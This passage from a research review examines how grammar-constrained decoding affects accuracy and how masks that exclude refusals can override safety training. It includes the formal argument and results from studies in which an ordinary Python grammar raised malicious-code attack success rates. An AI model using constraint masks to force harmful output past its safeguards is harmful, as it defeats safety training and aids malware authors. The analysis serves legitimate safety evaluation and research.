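SHIM was slightly faster than masking alone, possibly because it avoided paths that lead to long outputs. ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because running it to convergence would have taken too long. The comparison therefore shows how ASAp performs after 100 samples, not at convergence. With a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output, while SHIM needed three to four seconds. On one of four database queries, however, masking alone came closer than SHIM to the exact distribution.

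The OneStep method of Nie and colleagues looks only one token ahead, which takes even less computation. It checks which tokens the grammar would permit after each candidate and adds up their current probabilities. This takes less than half a millisecond per token and doesn't require running the model again. In one test on bracket strings, OneStep reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359, while the exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON schemas, OneStep increased the distance.

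### Base and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) examined how constraints affect accuracy on everyday tasks. They compared free and constrained output in eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, which have had only pretraining, and six were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow users' requests. In the constrained condition, the prompt asked for JSON and the Outlines engine enforced it.

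On SQuAD, a test of questions about a short passage, an output counted as correct if it contained the right answer:

| Model | Base, free | Base, constrained | Tuned, free | Tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
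| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

All six instruction-tuned models did worse under the constraint, by 8.3 percentage points on average. Only two of the five base models benefited, although Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often do. The scoring may favour unconstrained output because a longer reply has more chances to include the right phrase, though they limited replies to 64 tokens.

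The results were similar on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation. The tuned Llama model followed 84.1% of the instructions in free text and 52.6% in JSON. The other tuned models also lost accuracy, and again two of the five base models gained. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, because JSON requires punctuation and formatting that an instruction may forbid.

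Constraints helped more when the task was to write short biographies. Five of the six tuned models had a larger share of correct facts under the constraint. The tuned Llama model's share rose from 36.4% to 46.7%, but it gave about 45 facts per biography instead of 103, so it may have been more accurate partly because it attempted fewer facts.

For multiple-choice questions, the study used a prefill instead of a mask. The text `{"answer": "` came first, and the program then compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Most scores changed little, but two tuned models did worse in JSON form on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama fell from 54.4% in free form to 41.0% in JSON form, and Phi-3 fell from 67.4% to 55.4%.

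To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo looked at questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON. The first token of the answer had a lower probability in JSON, which suggests to them that the constraint forces models to use wording they are less confident about. This is consistent with the formula, but it is weak evidence that lower confidence caused the losses, because they picked cases in which the constrained answer was wrong, and a model is often less confident when it is wrong.

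### The prompt and the mask

The comparison above combined two changes, asking for JSON and enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested them separately in *The Format Tax*. They gave six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, problems in math, science and logic. The models answered first freely, then with a prompt that asked for a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX), and finally with the same prompt plus a mask.

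The prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and the loss appeared solely with the mask in only three of those 39. The mask raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the answers.

The prompt may do more damage than the mask because it shortens the reasoning. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed most. The mask may add little because a model prompted for JSON usually gives valid tokens most of the probability already. $Z$ is then close to 1, so dividing by it barely changes the probabilities of those tokens.

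A further test by Schall and de Melo supports this explanation. They kept the mask but used a prompt that did not mention the format. Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6% on SQuAD, and DeepSeek's fell from 53.3% to 4.8%. Most of the instruction-tuned models lost no more than a few points, and Phi-3 gained almost seven. So a mask can lower scores sharply when the prompt does not mention the format, but some models still perform well.

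Newer commercial models lost few or no points when Lee and colleagues asked them to answer in a particular format. Without a mask, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. But with a mask, GPT-5.4 nano did very badly in formats other than JSON. On math problems in XML, it scored 59 points below its free-form answers, often because it wrote a placeholder about solving the problem instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

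Most of the loss in the open models disappeared when they answered freely first and put the answer into the required format in a second pass. This significantly raised accuracy over a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model reason before a single formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which the model writes an unrestricted draft and then converts it under the constraint.

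Putting the reasoning inside the JSON is less reliable. When Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field before the answer, all eleven models did worse on SQuAD, and Phi-3's score fell from 63.2% to 36.8%.

### Correct form and correct content

A constraint is most useful when a model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form. In the test of five small models described earlier, Chavan also scored the content of the outputs from 0 to 1:

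| Model | Parameters | Content score, no mask | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Much of the improvement came from correcting data types. When asked to copy prices from a receipt, the smallest Qwen model and Phi-4-mini wrote them as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, and scored zero. With a mask that allowed only numbers, both models copied the prices correctly. Masks did not fix missing steps, such as the omitted email call described earlier.

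The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher with a mask than the 3-billion-parameter one did without. The mask also helped the larger model, which kept a slight lead when both used a mask. The smallest model had the lowest score with a mask. The test had only 14 tasks, which Chavan designed by hand, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

### When a constraint bans good answers

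Masks can also reject correct outputs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, call a constraint incomplete if it does this. They studied a tool that checks the types of values while a model writes TypeScript, a programming language. The tool doesn't support some legal features, such as calling a function that the program defines further down. If the model starts to write such a call, the tool blocks it, and the model has to continue with code to which it gave a low probability. Sometimes the model then produces rambling output until it reaches the time or token limit.

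In almost every test, the six models solved more problems without the tool. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% without it and 72.3% with it at a low temperature. The tool was supposed to prevent compilation errors, but the share of this model's programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, because some were unfinished.

Biagiola and colleagues used constraints on syntax alone and varied how complete they were. A complete constraint improved the results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete versions reduced the number of correct programs by up to 97% compared with the complete one. When refusing is the right response, a schema with no place for a refusal is incomplete in much the same way.

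## Why can a constraint stop a trained refusal?

Safety training can make a refusal very probable, but a mask reduces its probability to zero whenever the set of valid outputs contains no refusal. Stronger training doesn't prevent this.

### The formal argument

Let $R$ be the set of all replies that count as refusals, and let $L$ be the set of valid outputs, as before. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, describe safety training as an attempt to give $R$ a total probability close to 1 whenever a request is harmful. They then show that if $R$ and $L$ have no member in common, every refusal $y$ has the probability

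$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_t q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = 0$$

Most refusals outside $L$ contain a token after which no valid ending is possible, and the mask bans that token. The others are the beginning of a valid output, and for these the mask bans the end token. Either way, one factor in the product is zero, so the product is zero.

Training changes a token's logit by a finite amount, so it can't offset a mask that sets the logit to minus infinity. Adding 20 to the logit of a refusal's first token multiplies that token's odds by about 485 million, but if the mask excludes the token, its probability is still zero.

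The ban may come partway through the refusal. Suppose a mask enforces Python syntax and a model starts to write "Sorry, I can't help with that." Python's grammar treats `Sorry, I` as a pair of variable names, so the mask permits those words. It bans the next word because two names can't follow one another directly. The model can stop there, since `Sorry, I` is a grammatically complete program, or continue with something like an equals sign.

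The argument shows only that the model can't refuse. The output may still be harmless, depending on what else $L$ contains and how much probability the model assigns to it.

### Which of two strangers is more honest?

Suppose a user describes two strangers, A and B, and asks a model which is more honest. The description gives no evidence either way. The model declines to choose with probability 0.97, answers A with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.01.

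| Reply | No mask | Only A and B permitted | "Cannot tell" also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

If the mask permits only A and B, which have a total probability of 0.03, dividing each probability by that total raises A's to two thirds. Someone who saw only these answers might conclude that the model favors A, although without the mask it would nearly always have declined to choose. Adding a "cannot tell" option restores the original answer if that option receives the probability of declining.

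*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a similar case. Mazeika and colleagues had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between two groups. The later study asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. The study set these scales in the prompt rather than with a mask, so it doesn't test masking itself, but omitting "No preference" had much the same effect.

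A new option for declining may not receive all of the probability that the model gives to declining. The model might normally decline with a sentence that begins "There's no way" and give the label "cannot tell" very little probability. If the label's probability is only 0.001, the model will output it about 3% of the time under the mask. Listing the option in the prompt can help, because the model can then take it into account.

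Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested this with 300 harmful questions. Each came with four harmful options and a request to pick one and explain the choice. They then added a refusal as a fifth option and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the output harmful. They used no mask, so the models could also refuse in their own words.

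| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Llama chose the refusal option in 2.0% of cases but refused in its own words in another 33.3%. A mask that allowed only the five listed options would have blocked those other refusals.

Tests of bias also show that offering an "unknown" option may not prevent biased answers. *BBQ* (2021), a set of questions about social stereotypes, includes some without enough evidence for an answer, for which "unknown" is the correct choice. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured more bias when models picked from a list that included this choice than when they answered freely. The gap may be partly a measurement error, because another model classified the free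 answers and may have marked too many as "unknown". When *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) made an "Unknown" option more prominent in its prompt, many models gave fewer biased answers, but bias remained, and it increased in two smaller models.

### The ranking of the remaining outputs

In the honesty example, A is more likely than B under the mask because the model originally gave it twice the probability. Safety training may never have compared A with B. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a refusal depends only on the refusal's own probability. When that probability is 0.97, the loss is about 0.03, regardless of how the model divides the remaining probability among other replies.

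Preference training can also leave the order of the answers unchanged. Suppose that before training, the model declined with probability 0.10, said A with probability 0.60 and said B with probability 0.30. The reward function gives a high reward for declining and the same low reward for either answer. Under the reward formula given earlier, this raises the weight of declining relative to both answers. If the weight rises by a factor of 291, the probabilities become 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. A is still twice as likely as B, so under a mask that permits only A and B, the model answers as it would have before training.

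The order of the answers can change if the training data also compares them with each other. But according to Zhang and colleagues, safety data usually pairs a refusal with a harmful reply. These pairs teach a model to prefer the refusal, but don't directly compare a harmful program with a harmless one.

In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI company Enkrypt AI studied what models choose when they don't refuse. They gave seven models questions about social groups, including which of two people should receive authority or resources. On these questions, the models refused 16.1% of the time on average, and about 98% of their answers matched the stereotype. GPT-5.4-mini refused more often, 22.9% of the time, but every answer it gave was stereotypical.

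This suggests that training can teach a model to refuse without changing its preferences among the other answers. The evidence is indirect, because the models might have answered the refused questions differently if they had been unable to refuse. A model can also prefer answers that are not stereotypical. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, only 15.6% of its answers were stereotypical.

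### The model need not know about the mask

The model computes its logits from the prompt and the text so far, and the mask acts on them afterwards. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that constrained decoding requires no change to the model or the prompt. vLLM, a program for running open models, doesn't automatically add the schema to the prompt, according to an answer on its forum, *How does VLLM handle jsons for guided prompting*. Liquid AI's llama.cpp guide, *structured output*, therefore advises developers to describe the fields in the prompt as well.

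A model that has no description of the schema can't plan for it. It may give a token high probability as part of a sentence that the mask prevents it from finishing, as with `matrix` in the PyTorch example. In the honesty example, "A" could be the name of the first stranger or the first word of "A description like this can't settle it." The mask permits "A" in either case and then forces the output to end, so the first word of a refusal can be read as choosing the first stranger.

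Unlike a mask, a prompt that demands a choice can be ignored by the model. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave models a political questionnaire with increasingly forceful instructions to pick one of the listed answers. Two versions of GPT-4 rarely or never picked one, however forceful the instruction, whereas Mistral 7B v0.1 always did. A mask that allowed only the listed answers would have made every model pick one.

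To save time, some benchmarks compare only the probabilities of the answer letters and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. This constrains the answer in a similar way, though the benchmarks don't call it constrained decoding. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the letter chosen this way often differed from the answer the model wrote out, and that refusals were a major reason. On a set of opinion questions, Llama 2 7B Chat refused in 51.4% of its written responses. Scoring only the letters would still have produced a listed choice for every question, although one of the choices was "Refused".

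### Three separate effects

A constraint can stop a trained refusal in three ways, which follow from the earlier formula for a single masked step, $q(v \mid u) = p(v \mid u)/Z(u)$. First, the mask can exclude the tokens needed for a refusal from the permitted set $A(u)$, whose total probability is $Z(u)$. Second, the constraint can force some of the text in $u$, which then becomes context for every later token. Third, the required format may fall outside the range of requests and replies on which training shaped the model's probabilities $p$, so the learned refusal may not carry over.

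Removing the other tokens is enough to explain the honesty example. When the first token must be A or B, the constraint has not yet added any text, and the prompt can be the same as before.

Suppose a schema requires an "answer" field, limited to A or B, followed by a free-text "comment" field. If the model picks A, the text already reads `{"answer":"A","comment":"` when it reaches the comment. The mask permits almost any sentence there, including "I can't tell from this description." But text that gives an answer usually goes on to justify it, so the forced choice may make that refusal improbable. If the comment came first, the model could decline before it had to choose.

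Prefilling produces this effect without a mask. Prefilling may matter especially if training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, which is called shallow alignment. Forced text can also affect harmless output. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can drop significantly when a constraint makes a model split text into tokens in an unusual way.

An unfamiliar format can reduce refusals even when the model remains free to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) selected 154 questions about hazardous knowledge that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused to answer in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They measured the probability of "I", the token that began almost all of the model's refusals. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options. Adding an instruction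 to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

The instruction had the same effect in three wordings, whether it came from the developer or the user. Merely telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. There was no mask or forced text, so the instruction caused the drop. Qwen3-8B also switched to answering with a letter when given the instruction.

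The experiment doesn't show why the instruction had this effect. Safety training may have included too few examples in this format, or the model may have learned to follow formatting instructions so strongly that they outweighed the refusal. A small test by Chen and colleagues is consistent with the first explanation. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals in a multiple-choice format, mixed with harmless questions, it gave no unsafe answers to 60 new questions. But the training could also have taught the model to put refusal ahead of the instruction.

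A developer who asks for JSON in the prompt and enforces a schema may cause all three effects at once. A higher rate of harmful output then doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

### How much room each constraint leaves

The table shows how a model could still decline the honesty question under four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Where "I can't tell" could appear | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
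| Closed list of labels | In a label for declining | The developer has to include that label |
| Schema with a free-text field | In the field, as in `"comment":"I can't tell"` | Other required fields still need values |
| Code grammar with comments | In a comment, as in `# I can't tell` | The model rarely begins a refusal this way |
| Compulsory tool call | In a free-text argument | Software may treat the words as data |

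A free-text field leaves the most room for explanation, but software may not read it. If a program records only the "answer" field, it will store A even when the model withdraws that answer in the free-text field.

Zhang and colleagues treat prose refusals as generally invalid under a code grammar. A bare English sentence is usually invalid, but a standard Python grammar permits comments and quoted strings, and either can contain a refusal. A model may assign little probability to refusals in these forms because safety training mostly teaches it to refuse in ordinary prose.

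Code also gives a model ways to avoid harm without refusing. Under a Python grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to requests for malicious software with `pass`, a statement that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that any single fixed response, whether `pass` or a refusal in a comment, becomes unavailable if the grammar excludes it.

A model that must call a tool cannot refuse in prose. The "auto" setting described in *ToolChoice*, a reference page for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, lets the model write text instead of calling a tool. When a call is compulsory, the model could put "I can't help with that" in the "city" argument of a weather tool, but the service would probably look for a city with that name. If every argument accepts only values from a fixed list, the model cannot do even that. It may still be able to choose a harmless tool, if the developer has offered one.

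### Does every constraint weaken safety?

A mask that removes refusals can still reduce harm if it removes harmful outputs as well. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.97 and gives harmful help with probability 0.02. Its remaining replies, with a total probability of 0.01, are harmless. If a constraint excludes only the refusals, the chance of harm rises from 2% to 67%. Now suppose that harmful outputs with a total probability of 0.0001 fit the format, and harmless ones with 0.0099. Among valid outputs, the chance of harm is 1%, which is lower than without the constraint. (These figures ignore the distortion from masking one token at a time.)

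Some formats have no space for harmful instructions. A grammar that accepts only a date and an hour, for example, excludes both refusals and instructions for making a weapon. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by keeping their harmful questions and replacing the harmful options with harmless ones. The share of outputs that contained concrete procedures or otherwise made the harm much easier to carry out fell from between 26.7% and 71.0%, depending on the model and language, to 2.0% or less. The models still picked options in most cases, so requiring them to choose was not enough to produce this kind of harm.

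For the same reason, developers can also use constraints for safety. Zhang and colleagues note that most earlier safety research on constrained decoding used it to enforce protective rules.

Removing a mistaken refusal can also be an improvement. In *My Answer is C*, safety-trained models refused some questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. One model failed a whole subject when it answered in text, but did far better when the researchers scored only the answer letters.

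Findings on how forced choices affect opinions and values are also mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites research in which closed options changed models' answers and other research in which answers stayed fairly consistent across formats.

For malicious code, however, the evidence mostly supports the concern. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks, and a code grammar raised the attack success rate in all 20 combinations. The rate at which the code did what the request asked for also rose in 19 of them. The exception was Llama 3 8B on one benchmark, where the model attempted harmful code more often (the attack success rate rose from 48.65% to 70.10%) but produced working malicious code less often (26.98%, down from 33.96%). Zhang and colleagues don't explain the fall, but the mask may have pushed this model into code that it was less able to write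 correctly, as masks sometimes do with harmless programs.

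## What do experiments show when refusal is not a permitted output?

Zhang and colleagues sent ten models the same malicious coding requests twice, once without a constraint and once with an ordinary Python grammar. The grammar was the kind a developer might use to prevent syntax errors, and it contained no rule about harmful code.

### How the code experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues took 182 requests from RMCBench, a collection of malicious coding requests, and 320 from MalwareBench, which focuses on malware. Both benchmarks also contain requests with added wording meant to defeat safety training. The researchers left those out to measure the effect of the grammar alone.

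The team ran Llama 3 8B and four Qwen 2.5 models locally. It used an API to access the other five models on a provider's servers. These were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, and two MiniMax models.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the outputs on two measures. The attack success rate counts any output that carries out any part of the malicious request. The malicious rate is stricter and counts only code that does what the request asked. The judge read the code but did not run it. Zhang and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results.

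### How far the rates rose

Averaged over both benchmarks, the attack success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8% for the local models and from 22.0% to 67.4% for the API models. The malicious rate rose by fewer points, from 36.6% to 54.6% for the local models and from 11.0% to 36.6% for the API models. The table gives the attack success rate for each model.

| Model | RMCBench, no mask | RMCBench, grammar | MalwareBench, no mask | MalwareBench, grammar |
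|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.9% | 82.8% | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.9% | 92.9% | 62.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 85.5% | 69.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 81.0% | 53.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 48.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 55.5% | 31.9% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.8% | 53.5% | 22.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.8% | 66.3% | 10.9% | 64.7% |
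| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.4% | 84.6% | 23.8% | 80.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 85.5% | 20.3% | 81.4% |

The grammar reduced the share of outputs that were not harmful by about the same proportion in both groups, 60% for the local models and 58% for the API models. Without the grammar, that share was 45% for the local models and 78% for the API models. Because the API models started with a higher share, their average rate of harmful outputs rose more, by 45 points compared with 27, and this difference may not mean they are more sensitive to the grammar.

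The malicious rate rose by fewer points than the attack success rate, mainly because it started lower. With and without the grammar, it was about two thirds of the attack success rate for the local models and about half for the API models. The grammar therefore increased the number of harmful attempts but had little effect on how often an attempt fulfilled the request.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini stayed near 50%, partly because they often wrote code that did nothing. The effect also occurs in languages other than Python. With a grammar for Python, C++ or Java, the average attack success rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from well under 40% to more than 70%.

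Zhang and colleagues also tried six published attacks, most of which reword the request. On the local models, only one attack, designed specifically for code, raised both measures on average. It raised the attack success rate by 16 points. Some of the others lowered both measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose attacks can make a model worse at programming, whereas a grammar is designed to help with it.

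### How much the figures can support

Without the grammar, four of the five local models already produced harmful output for more than half of the RMCBench requests. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 74.2%, so the grammar could have removed refusals from at most about a quarter of its replies. Results from these four models are therefore weak evidence of how a constraint affects a model that usually refuses. GPT-OSS-120B and the two MiniMax models provide better evidence, because each had a rate below 25% on both benchmarks without the grammar and above 60% with it.

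Llama 3 8B's rate rose by only 3.1 points on RMCBench, or about six requests out of 182, compared with 21 points on MalwareBench. The judge still rated as harmless about 37% of the RMCBench outputs that the model produced under the grammar. Since the model could no longer refuse in ordinary prose, these outputs must have been something else, such as code that didn't carry out the request or a refusal inside a comment.

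The results also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen outputs by hand and agreed with the judge's attack-success rating on 87% of them and with its malicious-rate rating on 85%. If the judge's mistakes were equally common in both directions, the true rise would be larger than the measured one. But the mistakes could also have inflated the rise. For example, half of the 100 outputs could have come from runs with a grammar, and all 13 disagreements about attack success could have been harmless programs from those runs that the judge rated harmful. The attack-success rate under the grammar would then be 26 points too high. That would explain nearly all of the rise in the local models but leave a rise of about 19 points in the API models. Such a lopsided pattern is unlikely, but the overall agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

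The study covers only code, and a Python grammar allows almost any program, including malicious ones, unlike the narrow formats described earlier. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of banning refusals from the effect of the code the model had already written. Zhang and colleagues note that engines and providers apply grammars differently. They present their results as evidence of a general risk and don't claim that every system behaves the same way. They also propose a training method to counter the problem.

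### When the mask permits "None"

Sometimes a constraint allows the model to decline but makes it less likely to do so. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with harmless requests. The model had to name the right software tool out of ten, or write "None" if no tool was suitable, and the mask permitted all eleven answers. "None" was correct for 200 of the 400 test items. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) in English and Korean.

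Where "None" was the correct answer, masked answers did worse than free answers by up to 29.5 percentage points in four of the six combinations of model and language, and did not do clearly better in any.

Masked answers also had to fit on one line, while free answers could run to 256 tokens. To separate the effects of the mask and the length limit, Lee added a condition with the one-line limit but no mask. For the smallest model in Korean, the limit alone lowered correct use of "None" by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. In English, adding the mask to the one-line limit lowered the same model's correct use of "None" from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised its correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%, so the mask made it more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable.

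Where the mask helped, it mostly corrected the form of the answer. Across the study, it turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None", and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. The study tested small models choosing tools, so the result may not apply to larger models or harmful requests.

### Tests that read only the answer letters

Some researchers exclude refusals when they score a model's answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions and recorded the probabilities of the first token. It discarded every token that did not mean "yes" or "no", including the "As" that begins a reply such as "As an AI model I cannot", and calculated the answer from the rest.

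This is the same calculation as a single masked step. *Political Plasticity* (2026), a study of models' political leanings, uses a measure with a similar effect. It records whether "yes" or "no" is more probable, so it assigns a position on every question even to a model that nearly always declines to answer.

*My Answer is C* measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from its full written answer. Six open chat models answered 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, with the options in ten different orders. The letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

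Refusals accounted for much of this mismatch but had been easy to miss. Santurkar and colleagues, who turned the survey questions into a test for language models, had left "Refused" out of the possible answers and reported few refusals. But the written answers contained many, especially from models trained not to express opinions on sensitive issues.

Even when a model does answer, reading only the letters can also misrepresent its written answers. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options, and the letter mostly reflected the example in the prompt. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were generally less sensitive than the letters to changes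 in the prompt. The exception was a Mistral model whose written answers usually matched its first token.

Grading a model by the letters can also make it look less knowledgeable. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on the letters.

### Safety scores from multiple-choice questions

The absence of refusals changes what a safety benchmark's score means. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the answer options and asked Llama 3.1 8B each question ten times. The model refused in about 10% of its replies. When they restored the options and told it to give only a letter, it almost never refused, even on questions it had refused most of the time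 without the options. It answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused.

Epifantsev and colleagues checked which token was most probable in the whole vocabulary, so they would have detected a refusal if the model had started one. A score on this test therefore measures what a model knows, not whether it would refuse a user who asked the same question directly. Qwen3-8B also almost never refused in the multiple-choice format, but this is weaker evidence because it refused only about 1% of the time when the questions were open-ended.

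On some tests, the multiple-choice format makes models look less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on 220 matched items in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On 60 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, 94.3% of multiple-choice answers were safe, compared with 99.2% of open-ended answers. Fixed rules scored the multiple-choice answers and another model scored the open-ended ones, so part of this gap may come from the scoring.

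### What political questionnaires hide

The Political Compass Test asks people to rate 62 propositions on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice.

Without such a prompt, three of four GPT models and the open model Zephyr never gave a valid answer, and Llama 2 7B gave one for 6.5% of the propositions. Mistral 7B v0.1 complied most often, but still gave no valid answer for about a quarter of them.

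In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% refused outright. A forced choice therefore removes caveats and balanced arguments as well as refusals. A single "neutral" option would not capture all of these replies.

The study also prompted GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1 to write short opinion pieces with a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its opinion pieces. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. The models may therefore have tended to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece, regardless of the political content.

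Free-text answers also vary with the wording of the prompt, so they are not a fixed standard either. Rewording the request for an opinion piece led Mistral to contradict itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. In the multiple-choice test, small changes in wording led Mistral to contradict itself on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. These changes also moved the models' overall positions by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. The study recommends testing models in situations that resemble their actual use, and limiting any conclusion to those situations.

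### Later tests of political views

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues and collected free-text replies, which let models avoid taking a position. Another model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement, plus a category for those that avoided taking a position. GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies and Llama 3.2 1B in 55.02%. Versions that the team had trained to be liberal or conservative did so in 0.42% to 12.56% of theirs.

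Wachter and colleagues conclude that forced scales overstate political bias. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what users normally see. But a model that usually avoids a question may still lean strongly one way when a constraint makes it answer, as the stereotyped choices in Enkrypt AI's test suggest. The Wachter study is also a pilot that covers only two model families.

Newer models often respond to political questions without refusing, but many of their replies are neutral or mixed. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models neutrally worded prompts on 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. No model gave mostly refusals on any issue. GPT's replies were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition without reservation on 50. A test that allowed only "yes" or "no" would hide much of this difference.

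Refusal rates can also vary with language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models in four languages how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Gemini refused most often in German, Grok in French and Mistral in Romansh. A test that drops refusals may compare answers to a different set of questions in each language.

Repeating a question until the model answers can hide refusals in a similar way. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political stances, retried a prompt up to five times if it produced no usable rating, and excluded it from the stance results only if all six attempts failed. A model that refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, would still give a rating for about 74% of the prompts, because the chance of six refusals in a row is only 26%. *Framing the Narrative* reports first-attempt refusal rates separately. It also includes a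 version in which models write up to 50 words and three other models rate the stance. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also measures political bias from open replies.

### When a forced answer is useful

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied false refusals, which are refusals made by mistake, including in a task that asked models about the offensiveness of texts. When the prompt did not force an answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74.29% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.65%. More restrictive prompts generally reduced the refusals. A researcher who needs the ratings may prefer such a prompt, but should still report the refusals, because someone who asks the same question in an ordinary chat may get no answer.

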